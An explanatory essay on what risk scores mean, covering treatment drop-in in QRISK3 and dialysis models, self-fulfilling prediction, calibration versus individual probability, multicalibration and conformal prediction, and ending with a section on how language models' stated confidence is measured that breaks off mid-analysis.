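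They predicted death from only two characteristics, age and type of dialysis, using Cox regression, a standard method for modelling the time until an event. For the "ignore treatment" risk, they counted every death. For the composite risk, they counted a death or a transplant, whichever came first. For the "while untreated" risk, they modelled deaths and transplants separately and combined the results, so that a patient who received a transplant could not then be counted as dying untreated. They estimated the hypothetical risk in four ways, which differed in whether they used data from after a transplant and whether they adjusted for changes in patients' health during dialysis.

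For a 50-year-old starting haemodialysis, in which a machine filters the blood, the estimated risk of dying within ten years was 43% under the transplant practice of the time. If nobody received transplants, the estimated risk would be between 59% and 62%. The 43% includes a 34% chance of dying before getting a transplant, and the chance of being alive without one after ten years was 5%. Out of 100 such patients, then, about 61 would get a transplant, of whom about 9 would die within the ten years and 52 would still be alive.

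| After ten years, under the transplant practice of the time | Patients |
|---|---|
| Died before a transplant | 34 |
| Died after a transplant | 9 |
| Alive with a transplant | 52 |
| Alive without a transplant | 5 |

The composite risk is 95%, since all but five of these patients either died or received a transplant. Reading that figure as the risk of death would overstate the risk by more than 50 percentage points. The 34% is far below 59% because many patients leave dialysis for a transplant, so it is a poor measure of how dangerous ten years on dialysis would be. Transplants prevented an estimated 16 to 19 deaths per 100 patients over the ten years, which is the difference between 43% and 59 to 62%. This difference was smaller for 70-year-olds, who receive fewer transplants.

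The researchers meant these figures as an illustration, not for clinical use, and gave no margins of error. Any of the four could still appear on a screen as "ten-year risk", and dialysis models are often published without an explanation of which kind of risk they report.

### QRISK3 and the decision to take a statin

QRISK3 is a British calculator for a person's risk of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years. UK doctors use QRISK to decide whether to offer a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, and the threshold is a 10% risk (Lin, Poppe and colleagues, *Making predictions under interventions*, 2024). The relevant number for that decision is the person's risk without a statin. QRISK3's developers excluded people who were already taking statins at the start but ignored any statins that people began taking later, so the score is an "ignore treatment" risk.

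Suppose that people like a certain patient have an 11% risk without statins, that a statin lowers the risk by a quarter, and that 60% of these people start taking one straight away. Their average risk is then

0.4 × 11% + 0.6 × 8.25% = 9.35%.

A model trained on their records will correctly predict 9.35%. If the doctor takes this for the risk without treatment, the patient won't get a statin, because the number is below the 10% threshold. But it is below 10% only because most similar people did take one. Sperrin, Martin and colleagues (2017), in *Using marginal structural models to adjust for treatment drop-in*, warn of this and suggest that such a patient may need a statin immediately. They call it "treatment drop-in" when patients start treatment after the prediction but before the outcome. They distinguish the risk if a patient doesn't start treatment now but might later from the risk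 if the patient never starts. Excluding existing statin users, as QRISK3 does, gives at best the first of these.

The effect on real decisions is less clear. In *Prediction of Cardiovascular Disease Risk Accounting for Future Initiation of Statin Treatment*, Xu, Arnold and colleagues (2021) analysed the records of 1,678,727 people in England aged 40 to 85. For men aged 65, the average predicted risk was 17.3% in a model that ignored later statins and 18.5% in one that adjusted for them. For women of the same age, the figures were 9.9% and 10.4%. The adjustment raised the share of people at or above the 10% threshold from 55.6% to 57.1% among men and from 33.5% to 34.8% among women. It made the most difference to people in their sixties, many of whom were above the threshold anyway because of their age. Xu and colleagues concluded that the adjustment would change few treatment decisions under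 the British guidelines.

The published version of *Using marginal structural models to adjust for treatment drop-in* (2018) reports a bigger difference. Among 2,974,812 patients aged 25 to 84, an ordinary model put 22.6% above the 10% threshold, while a model of untreated risk put 26.2% above it. However, fewer than 6% of the patients started statins during the study. Only the second model adjusted for patients who left the database, so some of the difference may not be due to statins.

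The problem would be worse with a more common or more powerful treatment. The same researchers simulated a treatment that half the patients received at each of two times, and that halved the odds of the event each time. At a treatment threshold of 40%, a model that ignored treatment selected 2.9% of patients for treatment, while a model of untreated risk selected 29.2%. For British statin decisions, Xu and colleagues' results suggest that the misreading leaves only one or two people in a hundred undertreated.

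### Estimating a risk that nobody observed

Estimating untreated risk from only the people who never received treatment gives a lower death rate than everyone would have had without treatment. Doctors tend to treat patients who are getting worse, so those who remain untreated for ten years are often the ones who stayed healthy.

Statisticians can correct for this by giving some patients more weight than others. They divide the follow-up into short periods and estimate, from each patient's measurements so far, how likely that patient was to remain untreated in each period. They stop counting patients who start treatment. Those who are still untreated after period t receive the weight

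w(t) = 1 / [p(1) × p(2) × … × p(t)],

where p(k) is the patient's probability of remaining untreated in period k, given that treatment had not already started.

Suppose that blood pressure has risen in four similar patients and three of them start treatment. The fourth had a one-in-four chance of remaining untreated, so that patient counts as four, standing in for the other three. Once everyone has a weight, the untreated patients resemble the whole group as it would have been if nobody had started treatment. A model fitted to the weighted data then predicts untreated risk from what the doctor knows at the start. The 2018 study used a marginal structural model, which also keeps treated patients in the data and estimates the effect of treatment.

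Van Geloven and colleagues set out three assumptions that the method needs. The first, exchangeability, is that the records contain everything that influenced both the decision to treat and the outcome. If doctors gave statins to patients who looked unwell but didn't record how they looked, the weights will be wrong. Researchers can't detect this from the data, and only the people who made the decisions could say what they based them on. The second, consistency, is that people who remained untreated would have fared the same if the treatment had not existed. That could fail if people would live more carefully knowing that no drug was available. The third, positivity, is that some patients of every kind remained untreated. Researchers can partly check this one. If hospitals had sent every asthmatic patient with pneumonia to intensive care, the records would have contained no asthmatics with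 ordinary care to weight.

In the dialysis study, the four estimates of the hypothetical risk were within three percentage points of one another, but this is weak evidence that they were right, because all four relied on the same few measurements and only two adjusted for changes in patients' health. If doctors chose fitter patients for transplants in ways that these measurements missed, the patients who stayed on dialysis were sicker than average, and the estimates of 59 to 62% are too high. The statin study's estimate may also be biased. Its weighted model estimated that statins lowered the odds of a heart attack or stroke by about 10%, while clinical trials have found that they lower the risk by about 25%. Some of the difference could be due to people who stopped taking their tablets, but it could also be due to unrecorded reasons for prescribing them.

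Xu and colleagues built the 25% reduction from trials into their model instead of estimating the effect of statins from patient records, so they did not need to know why doctors had prescribed statins. They had to assume that the drugs work as well in everyday practice as in trials, and equally well for everyone. To check predictions of untreated risk, they used the same 25% figure to calculate when statin users would have had a heart attack or stroke without the drugs. In *Treatment Drop-in*, a commentary on the study, Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021) point out that this check is partly circular. It can show whether the rest of the model is accurate, but not whether 25% is the right reduction.

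The choice of method can change the estimate a great deal. Lin and colleagues compared several methods using data on 453,451 people in New Zealand. Among people with high blood pressure, the median five-year risk of cardiovascular disease was 4.9%. If these people lowered their blood pressure, the estimated median would be between 3.2% and 4.5%, depending on the method. Both ends of that range came from methods designed to estimate causes and effects. A patient deciding whether the effort was worthwhile could hear that it would lower the risk by 1.7 percentage points or by 0.4.

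### Asking again after treatment has started

Some people try to get untreated and treated risks from an ordinary calculator by changing its inputs. The 2021 commentary gives the example of a doctor who enters a lower weight into QRISK to show a patient the benefit of losing weight. Its authors had only anecdotal evidence of this practice but suspected it was widespread. An ordinary model has learned how risk differs between heavier and lighter people, who also differ in many other ways, so the change in its score may not match the change in risk when one person loses weight.

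In *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) developed and tested models of ten-year cardiovascular risk on the records of two million women and two million men in the UK. For Jane, an invented 65-year-old with type 2 diabetes and a systolic blood pressure of 140, an ordinary model gave a risk of 17.68% if she was taking blood-pressure drugs and 15.32% if she wasn't. Taken as advice, these figures would wrongly suggest that the drugs harm her. The likely reason for the difference is that doctors prescribe the drugs to people who are already at higher risk, so in the data a prescription is a sign of higher risk.

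When the researchers fixed the drugs' effect at the value found in trials, the model gave more sensible results, with a risk of 17.25% without the drugs and 12.79% with them. Jane then starts treatment and comes back three months later with her blood pressure down to 120. Nothing else about her has changed, so her risk on the drugs should still be about 12.79%. But the same model now gives 11.05%, because it counts the drugs' benefit twice, once because she is taking them and again because her blood pressure is lower. Its estimate of her risk without the drugs also drops, to 14.96%, although her blood pressure would probably rise again if she stopped taking them.

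Their remedy is to keep using Jane's blood pressure from before treatment. Her estimated risk is then 17.54% without the drugs and 13.01% with them at both visits. This assumes that her blood pressure would have stayed at 140 without the drugs, which becomes less plausible as the years pass. The method also becomes impractical when a patient is considering several changes at once, such as a statin, a diet and more exercise.

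For those cases, Sperrin and colleagues worked out how each change affects blood pressure, weight and cholesterol, and fixed the effects of these three factors on cardiovascular disease at values from earlier research. The average gap between predicted and observed risk was then 0.5 percentage points, compared with 0.1 for the ordinary model. They brought the gap back to 0.1 by using an ordinary prediction for a patient's first visit and applying the causal estimates only to later changes. Clinics would then have to keep the first-visit measurements for as long as they used the score.

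These tests assumed that the effects taken from earlier research were correct, much as in the statin study. The researchers also tried a weighted test that did not rely on those effects, and the combined model appeared miscalibrated. But few patients had followed the relevant treatment plan throughout, so a small number of them dominated the result. The same method also gave treatment effects in the wrong direction, which suggests that the data lacked important information about why people received treatment. It is therefore unclear whether the model was miscalibrated or the test was flawed.

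Changing the target also changed how well the models seemed to rank patients. On a measure similar to the AUROC, the ordinary model scored 0.869, while the models that predicted risk without blood-pressure drugs scored 0.880. The researchers attribute this to the targets, because the drugs lower the risk of people who would otherwise be at the top of the range. Without the drugs, patients' risks are further apart and easier to rank, so the higher score does not mean that those models are better.

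### When the prediction changes the treatment

A risk score can also change the outcomes it predicts, because doctors act on it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes an imaginary hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The hospital wants to use the treatment less because it has side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and reserves radiotherapy for the patients with the best predicted survival, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has taken the treatment away from the patients who benefited from it.

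Suppose there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour, and radiotherapy does not affect survival in patients with slow-growing tumours. The figures below are invented.

| Who receives radiotherapy | Survival, slow-growing tumours | Survival, fast-growing tumours | AUROC of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 60% | 40% | 0.60 |
| Only patients with slow-growing tumours | 60% | 20% | 0.71 |
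| Only patients with fast-growing tumours | 60% | 40% | 0.60 |

Twenty more patients die under the new policy, yet the model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71. It rises because the model predicted that patients with fast-growing tumours would do worse, and they did worse still after the hospital withdrew their treatment. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would conclude that the model had improved.

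If doctors give an effective drug to patients with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, those patients will have fewer heart attacks, and their risk will move closer to everyone else's. The model's AUROC may then fall because the model has helped. A hospital that dropped the model for that reason would end a successful policy.

Checking calibration would expose the harm in the radiotherapy example, because the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% now survive. But van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that good calibration after a model comes into use is not reassuring either. Their proof covers a model that divides patients into two groups, in a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one, and it assumes that the mix of patients stays the same.

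For a group of patients x, let r₁(x) be the chance of the outcome with treatment and r₀(x) the chance without it. Let a(x) be the share of the group that received treatment before the hospital adopted the model, and b(x) the share that receives it afterwards. The frequency of the outcome before adoption was

r₀(x) + a(x) · [r₁(x) − r₀(x)].

A model that was calibrated on the old records predicts exactly this number for the group. After adoption, the frequency is

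r₀(x) + b(x) · [r₁(x) − r₀(x)].

If the model is still calibrated, its unchanged prediction must equal this frequency as well. Subtracting one from the other gives

[b(x) − a(x)] · [r₁(x) − r₀(x)] = 0.

A product is zero only if one of its factors is zero, so either the group receives treatment as often as before, or treatment makes no difference to the group's outcome. Either way, the model has not changed anyone's outcome, and van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that it is not useful for treatment decisions.

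That conclusion is too strong if patients care about anything besides the predicted outcome. In the last row of the table, the hospital gives radiotherapy only to patients with fast-growing tumours. Survival is the same as when everyone received it, and the model is still calibrated, but 100 patients have avoided the side effects of a treatment that would not have helped them. In a model with more than two groups, several kinds of patients can share a score, and benefits to some could cancel harm to others without affecting calibration. The proof does show that, in this simple setting, a model meant to improve an outcome can't both improve that outcome and keep its original calibration.

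Poor calibration doesn't show whether using the score helped patients, because it can follow from better care, worse care or a change unrelated to the model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. Such a trial directly measures the effect of using the score, whatever risk the score refers to.

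### Decisions that an ordinary prediction can support

Some critics go further and reject any prediction model that doesn't estimate causes. One article held that such models "may be futile at best and actively harmful at worse". Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, call this overstated. Patients and doctors often want a prognosis, and an estimate of risk under current care provides one. Researchers can also use it to select participants for trials. The 2021 commentary, which argues for causal models, makes a similar exception for palliative care, where a family may want to know what to expect without hoping to change it.

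Seyedsalehi and colleagues also defend ordinary models as a way to find people who need more help. Their example is OxMIV, a tool that estimates the risk that someone with severe mental illness will commit a violent offence within a year. A high score means the risk is high even with the treatment such patients usually get. Doctors could respond with more frequent visits, treatment for drug or alcohol problems, or help with unstable housing. The score doesn't indicate which of these would work best, but it is reasonable to offer people at high risk an intervention that is known to lower the risk on average.

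They accept that choosing between treatments, or between treatment and none, requires causal methods. They add that those methods need assumptions nobody can test and measurements that many datasets lack, so a model of untreated risk isn't automatically more trustworthy than an ordinary one.

Their defence is convincing for prognosis and for adding to usual care, such as extra visits for a patient with a high OxMIV score, provided that usual care in the clinic resembles the care in the original data. It is weaker when scarce help has to go to those who would gain the most, because, as the radiotherapy example shows, they may not be the patients at highest risk. It also doesn't justify taking care away, such as cancelling existing visits for a patient with a low score, because those visits may be the reason the score is low.

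## Is the number about this person or about a group?

A risk score can predict the right event under the right treatment conditions and pass every calibration check without giving each patient's own chance of having the event. The checks only count how many people with a given score had the event, and very different individual chances can produce the same count. A patient who sees a score of 70% will still naturally take it as their own chance.

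If 100 people each have a score of 70%, each of them might have a 70% chance of the event, or 70 might be certain to have it and the other 30 certain not to. About 70 people have the event in either case, so the score is equally well calibrated. The variation in the count from group to group doesn't distinguish the two cases either. If everyone has a 70% chance, the count in a group of 100 will usually be between 61 and 79. It will vary just as much if each group is a random sample from a large population in which 70% of people are certain to have the event and the rest are certain not to.

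*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) gives a similar example with rain. In one world, every day has a 50% chance of rain. In another, God chose about half of all days at random before time began, and made rain certain on those days and impossible on the rest. Nobody could tell from the weather records which world they lived in.

### The base-rate forecaster

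*On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) compares two forecasters in a place where it rains on half of all days. The first ignores the weather and always says 50%, which is the base rate, or overall frequency, of rain. The second has a crystal ball, always says 0% or 100%, and is always right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but they score differently on other measures. The first has a Brier score of 0.25 and an AUROC of 0.5, while the second has a Brier score of 0 and an AUROC of 1.

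Calibration is still useful to someone who makes many similar decisions. According to *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, people can use calibrated probabilities to work out how many events will happen, though not which ones, and that is enough to compare policies. In the paper's example, carrying an umbrella on a dry day loses 1 point and getting caught in the rain without one loses 3. If the chance of rain is p, carrying the umbrella loses 1 − p points on average and leaving it at home loses 3p, so carrying it is better whenever p is above 25%.

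The table applies this rule to three invented forecasters over the same 100 days, 30 of them wet. All three are calibrated.

| Forecasts | Days with an umbrella | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 30% every day | 100 | 70 |
| 10% on 50 days, 50% on the other 50 | 50 | 40 |
| 0% on the dry days, 100% on the wet days | 30 | 0 |

In each case, the forecasts are calibrated, so the user could have worked out the total cost in advance from them alone. For the middle row, it is 50 × 0.5 × 1 for the days with an umbrella plus 50 × 0.1 × 3 for the days without one, or 40. Only forecasts that separate wet days from dry ones reduce the total.

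### One person, many reference classes

The obvious way to get closer to an individual is to count only similar people, but people can be similar in many ways. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, discuss a puzzle about 1,000 people at a rodeo, only 10 of whom paid to get in. Nine of the ten Boy Scouts there paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian Scout. The chance that he didn't pay is 99% going by everyone at the rodeo, 10% going by the Scouts and 33% going by the Canadians. (These exact counts happen to give Alfred away, because if he hadn't paid, nine other Scouts and two other Canadians would have, which makes eleven. With twelve payers instead of ten, the percentages would be the same after rounding and the puzzle would stand.)

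Philosophers call this the reference class problem. More data doesn't necessarily solve it. Dawid imagines a student, Karl, who is about to take a statistics exam. His chance of failing could be the share of his other exams that he has failed, or the share of other students who fail statistics. Both are reasonable, and they will usually differ. A better estimate would combine Karl's ability with the difficulty of the exam, but it isn't obvious how to do that.

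A forecaster also cannot use everything known about a person, because each added detail shrinks the group of people who match, until only that person is left and there is no frequency to count. Forecasters therefore choose a few characteristics. Dawid calls the resulting frequency an "individualized" risk, to distinguish it from a risk that belongs to one individual.

The actress Angelina Jolie wrote in 2013 that her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%. Dawid thinks the figure came from the website of a genetic testing company, Myriad Genetics, which gave risks of "up to 87%" by age 70 for people with a mutation in either of two genes. If so, her figure was the top of a range for a large group of people, stated without the age limit.

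Medical models often give different risk estimates for the same patient. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (Stern, 2010) points out that valid models with different risk factors can give one person very different risks. *Progression to the mean* (Sadatsafavi and Riley, 2026) explains that even with the same patients and risk factors, fitting the model differently can move someone across the threshold for treatment.

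### Does an individual have a true probability?

If probabilities are frequencies, only groups have them, and Alfred has no probability of his own. Supporters of the propensity view, such as the philosopher Karl Popper, hold that a single event can have an objective chance, much as a lump of arsenic has a tendency to kill even if nobody swallows it. Dawid objects that these supporters offer little guidance on how to measure such a chance, except by counting frequencies. A third view treats a probability as the odds at which a particular person would bet, given what they know. On this view, two people can give Alfred different probabilities without either being mistaken about a fact.

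In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) argues that the reference class problem affects the other interpretations of probability as well as the frequency view. He treats probabilities that depend on a description as basic, such as the chance that John Smith will live to 61, given that he is an Englishman of 50 with tuberculosis. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) agrees that changing the definition of probability doesn't remove the difficulty. It argues that the real question is which objective facts should limit how strongly a person believes something.

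*A Unifying Perspective* replies to Hájek that even a full description doesn't fix the number, because two mortality tables could give different figures for the same kind of Englishman. It treats every probability as the output of some method of prediction, and denies that the reference class problem is really a problem. It recommends choosing a method that is likely to be calibrated on the cases people care about. On this view, Jolie could rightly call 87% her own risk, as long as she understood that it depended on her doctors' method. This is sensible advice for a hospital with thousands of patients, but it helps a single patient less because she still has to decide which other patients' results matter to her.

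Dawid believes that objective individual risks don't exist, but he shows that frequencies restrict what a forecaster can reasonably say. If wet and dry days alternate, a forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain will fail a check of only every second day. The strictest check covers every set of days that someone could pick out using the forecaster's information. Dawid proved that if two forecasters with the same information both pass this check, their forecasts must grow closer and closer together.

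But his theorem concerns an endless series of forecasts. Changing any finite number of them makes no difference to the check, so the check can't determine the right number for one person. The agreed forecasts also depend on what information is available. One forecaster might give 40% for a set of days, while another with better instruments gives 10% for some of those days and 90% for the others, averaging 40%. Both can be right given what they know, even if the weather is fully determined in advance.

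### Calibration in many groups at once

A developer can't check calibration for one person but can check it in many groups to which that person belongs. Roth and Tolbert define a model as multicalibrated for a list of groups if its average prediction is close to the actual frequency in every group on the list. If f(X) is the prediction for a person with characteristics X, and ε is the largest acceptable error, every group G on the list must satisfy

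|E[f(X) | X in G] − P(Y = 1 | X in G)| ≤ ε.

The groups can overlap, and they can depend on the prediction itself, as in "women over 60 with a score of 20%". Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced the idea in 2018, with a way to achieve it. The developer looks for a group whose average prediction is wrong and shifts every prediction in that group by the size of the error. If the group makes up a share μ of the population and the error is d, the shift lowers the Brier score by μd². Correcting a 10-point error in a fifth of the population lowers it by 0.2 × 0.1² = 0.002. A shift may make the average wrong in an overlapping group, which then needs its own correction. But every correction lowers the Brier score, which can't go below zero, so the process must end.

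The result can still be wrong for everyone. Suppose the four combinations of age and sex below are equally common, and the figures are the share of each group with a certain disease.

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| 50 and over | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| All ages | 20% | 20% | 20% |

A model that gives everyone a risk of 20% can be calibrated for men, women, younger people and older people, yet be wrong by 10 points for each of the four combinations of sex and age. Calibrating it for each combination would fix this, but the same error could occur within a combination, for instance between smokers and non-smokers. As the groups are divided further, they eventually become too small to check. Roth and colleagues note that a model calibrated even for groups of one would give true individual probabilities, but that building it would take many observations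 of every exact kind of person.

Multicalibration protects a patient from the model's systematic errors about any listed group they belong to. The number can still be wrong for that patient, and two models that are multicalibrated for the same groups can give that patient different numbers.

### When two good models disagree

If two models are equally accurate but disagree about many people, choosing between them seems arbitrary. Roth and colleagues prove that nobody has to accept this, because the disagreement shows where to look for errors.

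Suppose a hospital has two models that predict a patient's risk of readmission. For each of 1,000 patients, model A predicts 60% and model B predicts 30%. Whatever share of these patients return, at least one model must be wrong by 15 points or more. If 350 return, A's predictions are 25 points too high, so the hospital lowers them by that amount for these patients, which improves A's Brier score. The hospital then looks for another large group in which one model's predictions are clearly higher than the other's. It keeps patients for whom A is higher separate from those for whom B is higher, so that the differences don't cancel out. Each round improves at least one model, and the process ends when the two agree about almost everyone.

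The amount of data needed doesn't depend on how complicated the models are or how much information they use about each person. Roth and Tolbert estimate that about 34,000 records would bring two fairly accurate models to within 5 percentage points of each other for 95% of people. Their estimate leaves out constant factors, so the real number could be considerably larger. The records must come from the population the hospital will use the models on, and both sides must accept them as evidence. The hospital must also be willing to change the form of its models. If it insists on simple formulas, for example, it may be unable to make the corrections.

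Roth and colleagues stress that the method guarantees agreement, not truth. Two forecasters who both say 50% every day already agree, although a forecaster who knew the outcomes in advance could do far better. The agreement also covers only the recorded outcome, so two models can agree on a person's chance of rearrest and both be wrong about the chance that the person reoffends.

The method also doesn't help everyone. Roth and colleagues imagine Kasey, who is among the 1% of people the models still disagree about. They admit they can say nothing about his true probability. But because such people are rare, an institution can treat them differently, by sending their cases to a panel of experts or by using whichever prediction is better for them. That policy is reasonable if the institution runs both models, but an institution that runs only one won't know that the models disagree about Kasey.

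### Ranges with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction outputs a set of possible answers instead of a single one, and guarantees how often the set contains the truth. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a doctor who tells patients how far a drug will lower their blood pressure.

In the simplest version, the developer trains a model on some of the patients and then measures its errors on others, say 99 of them. To cover 90% of outcomes, the developer takes the 90th smallest error. If that error is 6 mmHg, a new patient with a predicted fall of 12 mmHg gets a range of 6 to 18. If the new patient comes from the same population, the model's error for that patient is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the errors are ranked, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th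 smallest of the original 99. The 90% figure holds even for a bad model, though the ranges will be wide. For a diagnosis, the output would be a list of possible diseases instead of a range.

The 90% is an average over patients. It can hide large differences, as in this invented hospital.

| | Patients | Outcome inside the range | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 800 | 760 | 95% |
| Smaller group | 200 | 140 | 70% |
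| All patients | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The guarantee holds, but a patient in the smaller group is six times as likely as one in the larger group to get a range that misses the true value. Barber and colleagues point out that a method with 95% coverage overall could be wrong for every patient under 25 if there were few enough of them. A hospital that knows which group is worse off can rank the errors separately in each group. Both groups then get 90% coverage, and the smaller one gets wider ranges.

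### Why nobody can guarantee coverage for each person

Patients would prefer a range with a 90% chance of being right for someone exactly like them. Earlier researchers proved that, under conditions Barber and colleagues set out, any method that guarantees this must give ranges that are infinitely wide on average for almost every patient. The conditions are that the method has a limited amount of data and that its guarantee holds for any possible relationship between characteristics and outcomes. The characteristics must also vary so finely that no exact combination has any real chance of occurring twice, as with precise measurements of weight or blood pressure.

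This is because the data contain nobody exactly like the new patient. Without further assumptions, people with that exact combination of measurements might respond quite differently from everyone with similar measurements. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) reports similar results for estimating the average outcome among people with given characteristics. When the outcome is yes or no, that average is the individual probability.

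Asking for a weaker guarantee helps less than one might expect. Suppose a hospital wants 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least a fifth of its patients, including groups that nobody has thought of. It could aim for 98% coverage overall. Even if all the misses fell in one such group, they would affect at most 10% of its members (2 in every 20). But the ranges would be much wider. Barber and colleagues proved that, when characteristics vary this finely, no method can do substantially better than this crude solution.

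The theorems still allow two approaches. The hospital can name a manageable number of groups in advance and guarantee coverage in each. Or it can assume that similar patients have similar outcomes, in which case coverage for each kind of patient can approach 90% as the data grow. Most doctors would find that assumption reasonable, but the guarantee depends on it being true.

### What a patient can infer from a score

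A patient with a well-calibrated score of 17% can infer that about 17 in 100 people with that score will have the event, if the patient comes from a population like the one the score was tested on. Testing the score on a large sample gives good evidence about such a population. *A Unifying Perspective* gives a formula which implies that if predictions were 20 points too high on average across a population, fewer than 0.4% of random samples of 500 people would show an average error below 5 points.

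The patient can also use 17% as a personal estimate if, as Dawid requires, they have no reason to distinguish their own case from the others with that score. This condition no longer holds for Karl once someone learns that he is unusually bright. His chance of failing is then lower than the group's, but the group's figure can't show by how much. Similarly, a patient with a strong family history of heart disease has reason to think 17% is too low if the model didn't use family history. Such adjustments should usually be modest, because people often trust their own judgment of a case more than its past accuracy justifies.

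How much someone can rely on the number also depends on the decision. Someone who checks a rain forecast every morning will see the errors average out, while a patient choosing a cancer treatment may make that choice only once. *A Unifying Perspective* accepts that calibration over so few decisions is too much to hope for. A higher probability is still a reason to expect the event more strongly, but the paper suggests that people may sensibly be more cautious when the stakes are high and the decision won't be repeated.

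For decisions that institutions make about people, such as parole, Dawid suggests that the law could specify which characteristics a risk score should use. Using only a few would make the score less specific to each prisoner but easier to check. A prisoner could then appeal by making a good case that the score had left out something relevant.

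## What does a language model's stated confidence track?

The risk scores above came from models trained to predict a recorded event, so each score had a target, even if it was the wrong one. A language model learns mainly to predict text, and developers then train it further to give answers that people or automatic graders prefer. When it puts "90% confident" beside an answer, developers may never have fitted that number to a record of right and wrong answers. There are also at least four ways to get such a number from a model, and they measure different things.

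### Four numbers for one answer

Suppose a user asks a model which river is the longest in Europe, and the model answers "Danube". The correct answer is the Volga. The probabilities in this example are invented.

A language model generates text in pieces called tokens, and it gives every possible next token a probability. The token probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its pieces:

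P(answer | question) = P(t₁ | question) × P(t₂ | question, t₁) × …

*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the fact that one answer can be worded in several ways as one reason why the token probabilities of free text are not probabilities of answers. Suppose a model's first token is "Danube" with probability 42%, "The" with 40% and "Volga" with 18%. After "The", it continues with "Danube" 70% of the time and "Volga" 30%. The answer "Danube" has a token probability of 42%, but "The Danube" is the same answer and has a probability of 0.40 × 0.70 = 28%, so the model names the Danube with probability 42% + 28% = 70%. Longer answers have too many possible wordings to list.

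Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem because the answer is a single letter. But the number is still only the chance that the model outputs that letter, and training can change this chance without making the letter more likely to be right. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points on average, but the typical gap between token probability and accuracy widened by 13.1 points. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) describes another problem, caused by written reasoning. If the reasoning ends with "therefore the answer should be C", the probability of C as the next token largely reflects that the model has just written it.

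Saurav Kadavath and colleagues introduced a different method in 2022, which shows the model its answer and asks whether it is true. The number, called P(True), is the probability that the next token is "True". This is also a token probability, but for a verdict on the answer instead of the answer itself. The verdicts on different answers don't have to be consistent, so the model might give 80% to the Danube and 55% to the Volga, although only one river can be the longest.

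Agreement among repeated samples relies on randomness in how a model generates text. Someone asks the same question ten times and counts how many answers have the same meaning. If seven name the Danube and three name the Volga, the agreement is 70%. With more samples, the figure would settle at the model's probability of naming the Danube, in any wording. But a model that has learned a common mistake will repeat it. According to Hu and colleagues, GPT-4o may answer "7" more than 60% of the time when someone asks it for a random number from 1 to 10. This method counts the attempts that agree, whether or not they are right, whereas one of *CALIBER*'s training targets was the share of attempts that succeed.

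The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. In 2022, Stephanie Lin and colleagues trained a model to state its confidence, and in 2023 Katherine Tian and colleagues tested asking models directly. The answer, called verbal confidence, is generated text like any other. The model can produce it without counting its own errors or consulting its token probabilities. Like people, models tend to give round numbers. In one of Michael and colleagues' tests, 91.4% of the figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of five, compared with 61.1% from reasoning models, which write out their working first. Fewer than 1% of token probabilities were multiples of five.

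| Method | What the number is | Result for "Danube" |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Chance that the model outputs exactly this text | 42% |
| P(True) | Chance that it outputs "True" when shown this answer | 80% |
| Agreement among samples | Share of its ten answers that name the Danube | 70% |
| Verbal confidence | Percentage that it outputs on request | 90% |

All four numbers describe what the model outputs, and the answer is wrong whichever one the user sees. Any of the four could still be calibrated, but developers have to check this separately for each method and each kind of question.

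### Standing by an answer

Verbal confidence is often the only confidence number available, because many companies don't release token probabilities. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested whether verbal confidence predicts that an answer is right or that the model will later keep the answer.

In the first phase of the experiment, the model answered a question. Then, in a separate request, it saw its answer and rated how likely the answer was to be correct, either on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain" or as a number from 0 to 100. Neither request mentioned a later decision. In the second phase, the model saw the question and its answer again and chose whether to give the answer to a user or say "I don't know". The user was fictitious. The instructions urged caution and warned that some questions had no correct option.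 The design is based on experiments in which a rat makes a choice and then decides how long to wait for a reward.

Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B answered without written reasoning. Their questions came from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that Kumaran turned into multiple choice, and from the science and engineering parts of MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question. Most combinations of model and question set had 500 or 2,000 questions.

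For comparison, Kumaran also took the token probability of the chosen option and calibrated it on separate questions. The correction divides the logarithm of each option's probability by a constant T, exponentiates the results, and rescales them to add up to 1. With two options and T = 5, a probability of 99% becomes 71%. The best values of T ranged from 3.4 to 7.8, so the raw token probabilities were far too extreme. Kumaran did not correct verbal confidence this way, but this doesn't affect the main comparison because it uses the AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores.

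For each kind of confidence, Kumaran calculated

gap = AUROC for the later decision − AUROC for correctness.

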